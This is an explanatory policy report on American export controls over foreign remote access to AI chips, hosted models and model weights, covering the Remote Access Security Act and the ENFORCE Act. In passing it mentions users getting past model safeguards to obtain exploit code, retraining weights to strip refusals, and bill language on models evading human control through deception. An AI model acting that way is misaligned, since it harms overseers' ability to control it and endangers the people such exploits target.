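# Controlling foreign access to American AI over a network: the Remote Access Security Act, the ENFORCE Act and the case for and against

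## How foreign users reach American AI, and what export law controls

Export controls require government permission before certain goods, software or technical knowledge can go abroad. The United States has applied them to the most powerful AI chips since October 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), these controls are meant to keep the American lead in advanced chips and to slow China's progress in computing and AI, including for defense and intelligence.

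Export rules developed around things that someone ships or hands over, but people can use a good deal of AI from far away without moving it. An engineer in Shenzhen can log in to a chip in Malaysia or type a question to a model running in Virginia. People now disagree about whether governments can usefully control that kind of use. In 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill on the subject, and the Commerce Department temporarily barred foreigners from two American models and issued a rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

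### How export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the president power to control exports of "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to the Congressional Research Service (2021), BIS also chairs a process in which the Departments of Defense, State and Energy have a say.

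Most controls start from the Commerce Control List, which describes items by their technical features and gives each class a code. An exporter can usually work out from the code and the destination whether it needs a license, which is BIS's permission for the transaction. BIS also announces how it will treat license applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it will normally refuse them, while under "case-by-case review" it may approve them.

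American export rules still apply to an item after its first sale. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), they cover everything inside the United States, American-origin items wherever they are, and some foreign-made products with enough American content or technology. A Malaysian company that owns American AI chips may therefore need a license to resell them, even to a neighbor.

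Other controls, called end-use controls, require a license based on an item's intended use or user, not just its type. They generally apply only when the exporter has "knowledge" of that use, which limits the exporter's responsibility.

A deemed export happens without anything leaving the country. If an American company shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on its staff in California, the law treats that as an export to India. *Deemed Export*, a guide from SLAC, the national laboratory at Stanford, lists conversation, hands-on training and the reading of plans as ways this can happen.

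BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter. The law firm Miller & Chevalier describes these letters as private notices that BIS sees an unacceptable risk in some dealing. They are quick to use because BIS doesn't have to write a general rule first. In 2022, BIS used them to restrict sales of certain chips by Nvidia and AMD, the two main American designers of AI chips (McPherson, 2022).

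All of this depends on the definition of "export". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines it as an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States" of an item, or the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which is called a deemed export. Source code is a program in the form that programmers write and read. The definition of a deemed export expressly excludes object code, the compiled form that a machine executes. Someone who only uses a chip or a program remotely receives no item and sees no source code, and BIS has for years held that such use is not an export.

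### Buying chips

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of internal numbers using a very large body of data, which can occupy thousands of specialized chips for months. For an AI company in Shenzhen, the simplest way to get these chips is to buy them from Nvidia or a distributor.

Here a physical object crosses a border. The seller, the freight company and customs all handle it and keep records, and any of them can stop it. BIS can also stop it by refusing a license. The records are far from perfect, since middlemen in third countries can disguise the real buyer. The company can't avoid the license requirement by opening a subsidiary abroad. In guidance of May 31, 2026, BIS told exporters to keep seeking licenses for advanced chips going to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5, the list of countries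 under an American arms embargo, which includes China.

The US has several times changed which chips it lets China buy. In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for Chinese buyers, cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In 2023 BIS extended the controls to these chips, partly by counting a chip's total processing performance (TPP). TPP is roughly the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, so a chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000. Nvidia responded with the H20. In April 2025 the government required a license for that too. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) attributed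 this to the risk that the chip would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. By August BIS had approved H20 sales in return for 15% of the proceeds.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the rules further in January, moving Nvidia's stronger H200 and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second to qualify. The Shenzhen company can now apply for a quite powerful chip with some hope of getting it.

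Through all these changes, the controls applied to the physical chip and to the place or company receiving it. According to Latham & Watkins, the rules since 2022 stopped shipments to countries of concern but generally did not stop people there from remotely using the same chips in the United States or in any country that could import them freely. Hosted models similarly stayed accessible to foreign users, because users receive answers but not the model itself. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted some Chinese use of chips through third countries, including through cloud services, but the government never enforced it.

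### Renting chips

Suppose the company rents chips instead. It opens an account with a data center in Malaysia, uploads its code and training data, runs the job for three months and downloads the model it has trained. Data crosses the border in both directions, but the chips stay in Malaysia.

The data center's operator knows who holds the account, who pays, and how many chips the customer is using for how long, but it does not need to know what the customer is running. Nvidia sold the chips to the operator and may never learn the customer's name. BIS ordinarily knows even less unless it requires someone to report the information, which it has begun to do for some chips. Under the January 2026 rule, an applicant has to promise that the buyer will screen remote users through customer identity checks. BIS also asks for a list of remote users who are in, or have an ultimate parent in, any of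 eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The list is useful, but only as reliable as the operator's knowledge of who really owns its customers.

The operator can end the rental in a minute by closing the account. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has less direct control. A Malaysian operator may have no obligations to BIS as a seller of computing time, but it needs American chips. BIS's new rule of November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses that dependence. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows that the center will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS calls this "a logical extension of existing controls". The rule is formally an end-use control on the chip, so the people who supply and run the machine need a license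 to put it to that use, but the Shenzhen engineer doesn't need one to log in.

### Querying a hosted model

Instead of training a model, the company can use a web page or programming interface to send questions to a hosted model, which runs on its developer's servers. The company sends and receives text, but the model stays on those servers.

This route gives a private company the most visibility, because every prompt and reply passes through the provider's systems. The provider can see what a customer is doing as well as how much. It can be harder to establish who the customer is, because the account may belong to a reseller or a front company. The provider can also intervene in more ways than a company that rents out chips can. It can close an account, block a region, or train the model to refuse certain requests from anyone.

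A government has to work through the provider, as the American government did in June 2026 when the Commerce Department sent an is-informed letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The letter required a license before any foreign person could access Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it novel both to treat a model as an item under the EAR and to treat access to it as an export. The department has since withdrawn the order. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that a license "is no longer required" for either model.

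### Obtaining the weights

Finally, the company might get hold of the model itself. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored as an ordinary computer file. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. With the file on its own machines, the company can run the model without anybody watching, retrain it to remove its refusals, and pass copies on.

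The developer of a closed model keeps the weights secret, so a foreign company would have to buy, steal or be leaked a copy. The developer's security staff are the people best placed to notice and prevent this. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer can decide against publishing them, but after publication neither the developer nor a government can recall the copies. The think tank American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* cites a Reuters report that research institutions with ties to the Chinese military had used Llama, Meta's open-weight model, to build a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence.

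On this route, the entire model crosses the border. The AI Diffusion Rule added a listed control on weights, limited to certain advanced closed models, but that control has since been removed, like the rest of the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the November 2026 rule deleted the entry, number 4E091. General restrictions, such as those on dealings with foreign companies that BIS has blacklisted, can apply without such an entry.

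### Renting a machine and using a finished model

Export policy needs to distinguish renting chips from other kinds of cloud access. A rented chip provides only computing capacity, so the Shenzhen company has to supply its own data, methods and engineers. How much it gains depends heavily on how many chips it rents and for how long. A handful of chips for a week will not produce a leading model, but many thousands for several months might. A control can therefore set a threshold that leaves small customers alone. Cutting off the rental slows the company's future development, but the company keeps any models it has already trained.

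The American developer has already built a hosted model, so a user with no skill in AI can use it immediately. According to Mayer Brown, the worry that prompted the June order was that users could get past the safeguards and have the models find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. A few such answers might be enough to do harm, so the amount of use is a poor guide to the danger. However, the developer keeps the model, and a customer who loses access has only the replies it saved.

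Those replies can still be useful because of distillation, the training of one model on the answers of another. The company sends a hosted model a very large number of prompts and stores each one with its reply. It then trains its own model on these pairs, making it more likely to give the same reply to the same prompt. The copy is usually imperfect, but it acquires some of the original's ability even though the company never receives the American weights. Each prompt may look harmless on its own, so a provider trying to catch distillation has to look for patterns across many queries, and perhaps across many accounts.

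A company that uses distillation to copy a model still needs chips to train the copy, just as it needs them to run an open-weight model for many customers. A limit on rented chips therefore reduces what the company can do with the answers or weights it obtains elsewhere. But a company that cannot buy or rent enough chips can still put questions to a hosted model that runs on someone else's chips.

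There are four main views on what to do about this. Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, argue that the law should treat rented and purchased chips alike because both give a rival the same computing power. Others argue that foreigners should need a license to use the most powerful models. This is close to the thinking behind the ENFORCE Act, a bill to let BIS require licenses for exports of AI systems that could threaten national security. Critics of both approaches reply that controls on access would harm American companies, universities and allies more than they would harm China. A fourth group would place the main responsibility on providers, requiring them to identify their customers, watch for misuse and report it.

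## The view that renting a chip should be controlled like buying one

Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act argue that the United States restricts advanced chips because of what a rival could compute with them, and that the location of the chips makes little difference to that. A model that the Shenzhen company trains in Malaysia is as good as one it trains at home. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, told the House in January 2026, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either."

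The bill's sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, called remote access a "major loophole" in the floor debate (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), saying it lets the Chinese Communist Party sidestep controls on hardware. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, is a cosponsor, and the committee applauded the bill's passage, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group tied to the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, has endorsed the bill. The bill also has plenty of Democratic support. Representative Gabe Amo of Rhode Island argued in the debate that existing law does not explicitly cover remote access, and that President Trump had rescinded Biden's AI Diffusion Rule without replacing it.

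The case for controlling rentals gets stronger as controls on purchases get tighter. A Chinese company that can't buy a chip has more reason to rent one, and renting spares it the cost of a data center and the risks of smuggling. It may also get newer hardware than any exporter could legally sell it.

One reply is that renting is safer than selling, because a chip sold to China cannot be recovered, while an operator can end a rental in a minute. A worried government might therefore prefer Chinese companies to rent. But someone has to know about the rental and be able and willing to stop it. The Malaysian operator could stop it but is making money from the customer. BIS, which has the motive, needs a legal basis to act. By the time anyone closes the account, the customer may have downloaded a finished model.

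Treating renting like buying also doesn't settle which chips to allow or how to compare quantities. In the month of the House vote, BIS opened Nvidia's H200 to case-by-case sales to China. On this principle, a Chinese company that could get a license to buy an H200 should be able to rent one on similar terms, but the principle doesn't determine whether the H200 is the right limit. Quantities are harder to compare because a rental has a duration. A company that rents 1,000 chips for three months gets a sixteenth of the computing it would get from owning them for four years, so a rule that treated the two alike would have to count chips multiplied by time.

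Amo cited how hard China and Russia have tried to get around the existing controls as evidence that the controls work. Those efforts show that the controls are a nuisance to both countries, but not that either has much less computing power as a result. That depends on how much they still obtain by other routes.

### Chinese companies that rented chips abroad

The Wall Street Journal reported two of the clearest cases in 2025. That March, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a data center there, which would be around 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server. The engineers planned to build a model in Malaysia and take it home.

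The second case involved INF Tech, an AI startup in Shanghai. The newspaper reported in November 2025 that INF Tech had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta. The Indonesian telecom company Indosat had bought them, in 32 server racks, for about $100 million. Blackwell is a generation ahead of the H200, so INF Tech was getting access to a chip that no exporter could have sold it in China. The rules at the time generally allowed such remote access.

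A single rental of a couple of thousand chips can support training a competitive model. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of the weaker H800s. Two cases are too few to establish how common such rentals are, and estimates of the total vary.

The best-known and least settled case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips, according to McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. American officials have also accused a former Megaspeed executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, trace the recent momentum in Congress to revelations that this executive had an affair with Nvidia's chief executive,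 Jensen Huang. Huang has denied sharing sensitive information. BIS's November rule on rented chips was the first policy response to the scandal, according to Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*.

The INF Tech case in Jakarta is better evidence for the bill than the Megaspeed case, because nobody involved needed to break a rule. The Megaspeed allegations are unproven, and some concern espionage, which other laws already cover.

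### The House bill, clause by clause

The version of the *Remote Access Security Act* (H.R. 2683) that the U.S. House passed is short. It amends ten sections of ECRA, mostly by adding "remote access" to existing lists of exports and other transfers. Its effect depends mostly on the new definition of remote access, which has several parts.

Under the bill, remote access means access by a "foreign person", as ECRA already defines that term. The definition doesn't list countries, so it covers both a French bank and a Canadian professor in Toronto.

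At least one supporter, the cosponsor Representative Michael Baumgartner, described the bill to the House as narrower than this. He told members that its definition covered only "foreign persons of concern", and listed four countries: China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Iran, North Korea and Russia. The Senate's version has such a limit, but the text before the House did not. ECRA's power over ordinary exports has no country limit either, and BIS writes rules that treat Canada very differently from China. Supporters presumably expect BIS to do the same under this bill, but the text would let a future commerce secretary go well beyond those four countries.

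The bill covers any item subject to American export jurisdiction, whether or not it is on the Commerce Control List. This includes American chips in a Malaysian data center, because American export rules still apply to them abroad.

For access to count as remote, the foreign person must reach the item through a network, such as the internet or a cloud service, from somewhere other than the item's physical location. The four engineers with the suitcases were using the chips remotely if they logged in from a hotel across town, but not if they worked at a keyboard inside the Malaysian data center. BIS would have to try other controls to reach people working on site.

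The bill requires that the access happen on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". BIS can ordinarily impose civil penalties for export violations without proving fault, so this wording looks meant to protect a careful provider that a front company has deceived. But the drafting awkwardly attaches the state of mind to the foreign person's access, when the carelessness that matters will usually be the provider's. The bill leaves the higher standard for criminal cases unchanged.

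The bill covers access only if the commerce secretary determines that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. "Could" is a low standard, and the bill has no criteria or procedure for making the determination. The secretary must assess the use of the item, not the particular user, so one determination about a type of chip might cover every foreign customer for it.

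The *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) that Lawler introduced in April of that year had neither the state-of-mind wording nor the risk finding, which were added later. It would also have let the secretary add "any other form of access" by regulation. The bill the House passed was therefore somewhat narrower.

The bill extends BIS's licensing powers to remote access, including "the provision thereof", so BIS could require a license from the company that rents out the chips as well as from the customer. Requiring one from the provider would be more useful, since BIS has few ways to make an engineer in Shenzhen apply for a license. The Malaysian operator could need a license to rent out chips it installed years ago, even if it never imports another one.

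ECRA's existing penalties would apply. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The civil penalty is the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. BIS can also bar violators from exporting, and the bill would let it bar them from using controlled items remotely or providing access to them, which could hurt a cloud company more than the fine.

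The secretary would have to keep the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee informed about planned rules on remote access, the risk each rule addresses and its likely effect on the American economy, but the committees could not veto the rules.

If the bill became law tomorrow, the Shenzhen company could keep renting chips under whatever rules already applied. Before the bill restricted those rentals, the secretary would have to make the risk finding and BIS would have to write a license requirement. BIS could make that requirement strict or lenient, or never write one.

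Some descriptions of the bill skip this step. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) described it as prohibiting foreign entities from remotely accessing controlled items without a license. FDD Action wrote that, because of the bill, adversaries "can no longer reach" technology they are barred from acquiring physically. BIS might use the power to impose such restrictions, but the bill itself does not impose them. The bill also authorizes no new money, as Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026) pointed out, so BIS would have to police a new kind of transaction with its existing budget.

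### The narrower Senate bill

The Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), S. 3519, has the same title and general purpose as the House bill but would give the Commerce Department much less power. Republicans Dave McCormick and Tom Cotton introduced it in December 2025 with Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons.

| | House bill (H.R. 2683) | Senate bill (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| User | Any foreign person | Governments of listed countries, including China; companies located or headquartered there, or with an ultimate parent there; people under those governments' jurisdiction |
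| Item | Anything subject to American export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Connection | Any network connection | Only a cloud infrastructure service |
| User's location | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
| Risk finding | Use of the item "could pose a serious risk" | Use of the item "has demonstrated a serious risk" |
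| Duration | No end date | Power expires after ten years |

The Senate bill would still cover the standard case, because a Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company counts as Chinese through its parent and advanced AI chips are on the Commerce Control List. The bill would not cover a French bank unless the bank's ultimate parent was in one of the listed countries.

The Senate bill's risk finding could come too late to prevent harm. The bill's examples of what would demonstrate a serious risk include training a model that makes weapons of mass destruction substantially easier to build, or one that uses deception to evade human control. Read strictly, the word "demonstrated" might oblige the secretary to wait until someone has used a chip in such a way, which would suit a penalty for misconduct better than a preventive control. A looser reading would let the secretary rely on what earlier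 models trained on similar chips have done, but a cloud company could challenge it in court.

The Senate bill would also require more explanation from the secretary, who would have to tell Congress how planned rules might affect the competitiveness of American cloud companies and publish a report within a year on matters such as privacy and compliance costs. These provisions respond to the objection that the cost of access controls to American companies would outweigh the benefits.

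### Whether the bills reach a hosted model

Supporters talk mostly about chips, but ECRA covers software and technology as well as hardware. Baker McKenzie describes the House bill as extending controls to cover remote access to all three, so the bill might also let BIS require a license before a foreigner can ask an American model a question.

A foreign person in Paris could type a question over the internet to a model running on servers in Virginia. The model's weights and the program that runs them are in the United States, which is enough for jurisdiction if they count as "items". The secretary could find that use of a model with strong hacking abilities "could pose a serious risk". The model would not have to be on the Commerce Control List, so it would not matter that BIS deleted the entry for model weights in November 2026.

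The House text probably covers hosted models, although the bill never explains what "access" means. A provider could argue that the user in Paris, who never opens or copies the weights, is using a service and has no access to the weights themselves. But someone who rents a chip doesn't hold the chip either, and the bill's purpose is to treat that person as having access to it. It would be hard to read the word broadly for chips and narrowly for models. None of the members who spoke in the January debate mentioned hosted models. Huizenga came closest, referring to restricting China's cloud-based access to "our most advanced AI technologies".

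The Senate bill almost certainly does not cover access to chatbots. It applies only to cloud infrastructure services, a term it borrows from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for technical standards. The agency's definition requires that customers be able to run software they choose, which people can do on a rented server but not through a chatbot. The model's weights are also not on the Commerce Control List. The chips that run the model are listed, but that would not change the result, because the chatbot user isn't renting them as infrastructure.

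For anyone who wants to control hosted models, then, the choice between the two texts matters a great deal.

### Two votes in the House

The House first passed a Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 8152, on September 9, 2024. Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 8152* records a voice vote, so there is no list of how each member voted. The Senate sent the bill to its Banking Committee the next day, and it expired there when that Congress ended.

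Lawler introduced H.R. 2683 in April 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0. The House took it up on January 12, 2026 under a fast procedure for bills with wide support, which limits debate to 40 minutes, allows no amendments from the floor and requires a two-thirds majority. Members debated it for about 14 minutes. The House passed it that day 369 to 22, with 39 members not voting, according to the Congressional Record.

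All 22 opponents were Republicans, according to Chemical Facility Security News. None of them spoke in the debate, and their reasons are not on record. Attributing to them the objections that others have made about cost or government power would be guesswork. With no opposing speaker, nobody corrected Baumgartner's account of whom the bill covers.

The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee on January 13. As of June, Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* listed no later action.

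### The defense bill

With the bill stuck in committee, its supporters turned to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In June 2026 Lawler offered the entire House text as an amendment to it (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

Language on remote access reached the final negotiations in a different measure, the AI Overwatch Act. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had secured its inclusion in the Senate's defense bill by July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), it also targets Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centers, with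 language that McCormick backed. Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, where the House bill had stalled, was the last lawmaker whose approval the act needed, and he agreed on December 3.

The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on December 8. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that the text would make the Commerce Department start requiring licenses for remote access to AI chips. It was not law as of that day, but Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote on it within the week.

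If McGuire's reading is right, the defense bill would require the Commerce Department to act, while H.R. 2683 would only allow it to. The defense bill would also be limited to AI chips, so it would not give the department the broad power over software and models that H.R. 2683 seems to give it.

It would also have an advantage over BIS's November rule for those who want the control to last. A later administration can withdraw a rule, as the Trump administration did with Biden's, but only Congress could repeal a license requirement written into law.

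## The view that foreign use of powerful models should need a license

Chip controls slow the building of new models but do much less to limit the use of existing ones. A foreign intelligence service that wants to use an American model's hacking abilities needs only the weights and a few machines to run them on, or an account with the developer. People who hold this view therefore think the government should be able to license access to the most dangerous models themselves.

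Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a bill along these lines in May 2024. The committee's *Bipartisan Coalition Introduces Monumental Bill Giving Admin Authority to Export Control* quotes him as saying that the government can keep critical hardware from hostile militaries but has no "clear tools" to keep AI systems from them. The committee warned in a summary that a leading American company could sell its most powerful system to China "without having to even apply for a license".

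*The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race against China* (2024), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, gives a legal and an economic reason to pass the Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act, or ENFORCE Act. The legal reason is that BIS plainly has authority over chips and ordinary software, but it is unclear whether export law covers a neural network's weights, the "giant list of numbers" on which its abilities depend. The economic reason is that models are much easier to move than the missiles and other arms the United States kept from the Soviet Union during the Cold War. The foundation expects advanced models to become similarly dangerous, and a model that cost billions of dollars to train is "essentially costless to move across borders".

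The comparison with missiles supports acting before the first copy of a model goes abroad, because a license requirement can do little once copies are circulating. But it oversimplifies the problem, because companies with closed models already keep the weights secret for commercial reasons, and few would sell them to a Chinese rival. Foreigners mostly use American models by querying hosted ones or downloading open-weight ones. A law that only stopped companies from selling secret weights would therefore prevent few sales, so it matters whether the ENFORCE Act also covers hosted and open-weight models.

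### Which models the bill would cover

U.S. Congress' *ENFORCE Act* (2024), the text that McCaul introduced on May 8, applies to "covered artificial intelligence systems". An AI system here means any software or hardware implementation of AI, and the definition expressly includes weights. Such a system is covered if it performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security and foreign policy. The bill gives three examples:

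- making it substantially easier for experts or non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling cyberattacks on a wide range of targets by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The definition also covers a model that doesn't show these abilities now if it "could foreseeably be modified to exhibit" them, or if it can reasonably be expected to have them because it resembles a model in which they emerged unexpectedly. BIS could therefore act before anyone had demonstrated the danger in that model. But developers would find it harder to know whether their models were covered, since people can modify almost any capable model and may disagree about what was foreseeable.

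A model with dangerous abilities would meet the definition "even if" its developer has added technical measures to stop users from exploiting them. This makes sense for weights, because whoever holds them can remove the safeguards, but it is harsher on a hosted model, where the developer can repair a safeguard that fails. BIS could consider good safeguards when deciding whether to grant a license, but the bill doesn't require it to.

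This definition is only interim. The commerce secretary would have 365 days to write a final one by regulation, in consultation with the secretaries of state, defense and energy, and would then update it as necessary. If the secretary missed the deadline, the interim definition would stay in force. Congress would in effect be leaving the choice of models to the Commerce Department, because the final definition need not resemble the interim one. In writing it, the secretary need only consider "technical and non-technical factors", including those that best promote national security.

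Supporters have described the bill as narrower than its text. According to the committee's announcement, BIS would get no authority over existing systems, but the definition has no exemption for models released before the bill becomes law. The Foundation for American Innovation wrote of controls on exports to "foreign entities of concern", but the bill names no countries or companies. The bill also extends the same powers to other "emerging and foundational technologies" that the government has identified as essential to national security, which need not involve AI.

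Like the Remote Access Security Act, the ENFORCE Act would create a power without using it.

### Power over what Americans do

The ENFORCE Act would let the president require a license for an American's services as well as for exports. ECRA, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, already requires the president to control what "United States persons, wherever located" do in relation to nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military, security or intelligence services, among other things. The bill would also let the president control what they do in relation to covered AI systems.

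Johnson, Galan and colleagues (2024) explain in *The ENFORCE Act*, an analysis from the law firm Snell & Wilmer, that United States persons include citizens, permanent residents, refugees and companies organized under American law, along with those companies' foreign branches. Any of them might need a license for an activity that "may support" the design, development, use, operation or maintenance of a covered system, or for services relating to one. An American engineer who joins a laboratory in Beijing could need a license even without bringing any American files or machines. The system could be Chinese, since the definition of a covered system doesn't require it to be American.

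In its summary, the committee gives as a main reason for the bill that Americans can otherwise help Chinese laboratories develop systems capable of advancing bioweapons or hacking American infrastructure, "with no way for BIS to respond". This overstates the gap, because ECRA already provides power over an American's activities if the laboratory works for the Chinese military or intelligence services. The bill would mainly add power over work for civilian laboratories whose models are dangerous.

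The same power offers the best way to control foreign use of hosted models. When a user in Shenzhen sends a prompt to an American model, the weights do not move, so BIS would struggle to call this an export under the definition it has long used. But the American company running the model is operating a covered system and performing a service with it. BIS could require a license for that service without deciding whether anything had crossed the border.

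BIS could also impose the requirement by an is-informed letter, because ECRA allows such letters for certain activities and the ENFORCE Act would add AI services to them. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was an is-informed letter, but it did not rest on a statute that mentioned AI.

The power over services may be wider than its supporters intended. The relevant clause covers activities that support a covered system's development or use, even if no foreigner is involved. Read literally, it would let the president require an American company to get a license before developing a powerful model for American customers. A court might well reject that reading, because ECRA's declared purposes concern exports and foreign threats. But the bill doesn't rule it out, though it easily could have.

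### Whether open-weight models would be exempt

McCaul told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the bill would let BIS write controls on closed systems "without stifling U.S. innovation or affecting open-source models". The bill as introduced does not exempt open-source models. Its definition covers both secret and public weights, and its language on foreseeable modification fits open-weight models especially well, since anyone who downloads one can retrain it.

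McCaul could reply that the bill restricts no model by itself and that BIS could choose to leave open models alone, but the same is true of closed models. Reuters' *US lawmakers unveil bill to make it easier to restrict exports*, which covered the bill's introduction, contradicted McCaul, reporting that the bill would remove legal obstacles to controlling exports of open-source AI.

Those obstacles come from another statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), under which presidents impose most economic sanctions. Since 1988, IEEPA has barred the president from using it to restrict the export of informational materials. Congress widened the exemption in 1994. It now protects "any information or informational materials", such as publications, films, photographs and news feeds, whatever the format or medium.

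Section 1754(b) of ECRA forbids BIS to use its export powers on an item that IEEPA's exemptions protect. A developer who publishes a model could therefore argue that its weights are information and that BIS may not restrict their export. BIS could reasonably answer that the examples listed in IEEPA are mostly things people read, watch or listen to, while a computer runs a model to do work. But the government could still lose that argument in court.

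The exemption does not protect exports "otherwise controlled" under section 5 of the Export Administration Act of 1979, or under section 6 where the controls promote nonproliferation or antiterrorism. Congress repealed both sections when it passed ECRA in 2018 but left IEEPA's references to them in place, so it is unclear how much of this exception still has legal effect.

The ENFORCE Act would replace both references with a single one to section 1754 of ECRA. In its summary, the committee describes this as updating an outdated citation, but the change would also enlarge the exception. Under the old wording, a control under section 6 counted only if it served one of the two named policies. The Act would drop that condition, so any export that BIS controlled under section 1754, for whatever reason, would lose the exemption.

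The new wording would also make the two statutes circular. BIS could not control an item under ECRA if IEEPA protected it, but IEEPA would not protect an item that BIS controlled under ECRA. Congress would presumably intend the control to prevail, because otherwise the amendment would achieve very little. But a developer could still argue that BIS had no authority to impose the control. This is poor drafting for a bill that Reuters described as meant to protect AI controls from legal challenge.

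Another provision, section 1758(b)(4)(A) of ECRA, applies to emerging and foundational technologies. It bars the secretary from using section 1758 to control technology described in IEEPA's exemptions, or technology whose export another law forbids the government to regulate. The ENFORCE Act as introduced does not change this wording, but the wording depends on IEEPA's list, so the protection would probably shrink along with that list. Removing the reference to IEEPA from section 1758(b)(4)(A) would not by itself end the protection, because section 1754(b) separately applies the same limit to exports under this part of ECRA.

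The protection for informational materials would therefore weaken but not disappear. A newspaper or a film would remain exempt unless BIS imposed a control on it, and the First Amendment would be an obstacle to most such controls. For open weights, the statute's limit on BIS would largely depend on what BIS itself chose to control. McCaul's assurance was at best a prediction about how BIS would use the power.

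### Why the bill did not become law

The committee approved the ENFORCE Act by 43 votes to 3 on May 22, 2024, two weeks after its introduction, MeriTalk reported. The committee had first amended the text, according to LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024). The bill's sponsors came from both parties and included Lawler, the sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act.

Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the annual defense bill. Akin Gump's *House Armed Services Approves FY25 NDAA with AI Provisions* lists it among the amendments members filed before the full House took up the defense bill. The June 2024 amendment would have ended the new powers after five years, whereas the introduced bill had no end date. Neither version became law, and the bill expired with that Congress in January 2025.

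No member appears to have reintroduced the ENFORCE Act. McCaul offered an amendment to the defense bill in June 2026, but it concerns how BIS handles licenses and is-informed letters. Of the two approaches that the House Foreign Affairs Committee backed in 2024, only the remote-access approach is still before Congress.

### The control on model weights

Eight months after the committee's vote, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed export controls on some model weights without waiting for the ENFORCE Act. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List to cover them. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, so BIS had classed the weights as technology and decided that existing law let it control their export.

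The BIS entry covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 1,000 trillion operations a second, would take nearly four months at full speed to do that many. The 2,400 or so chips that the Beijing engineers' employer rented in Malaysia would take about 16 months if they ran at the same speed. A developer could therefore rent a substantial cluster and still produce a model below the threshold.

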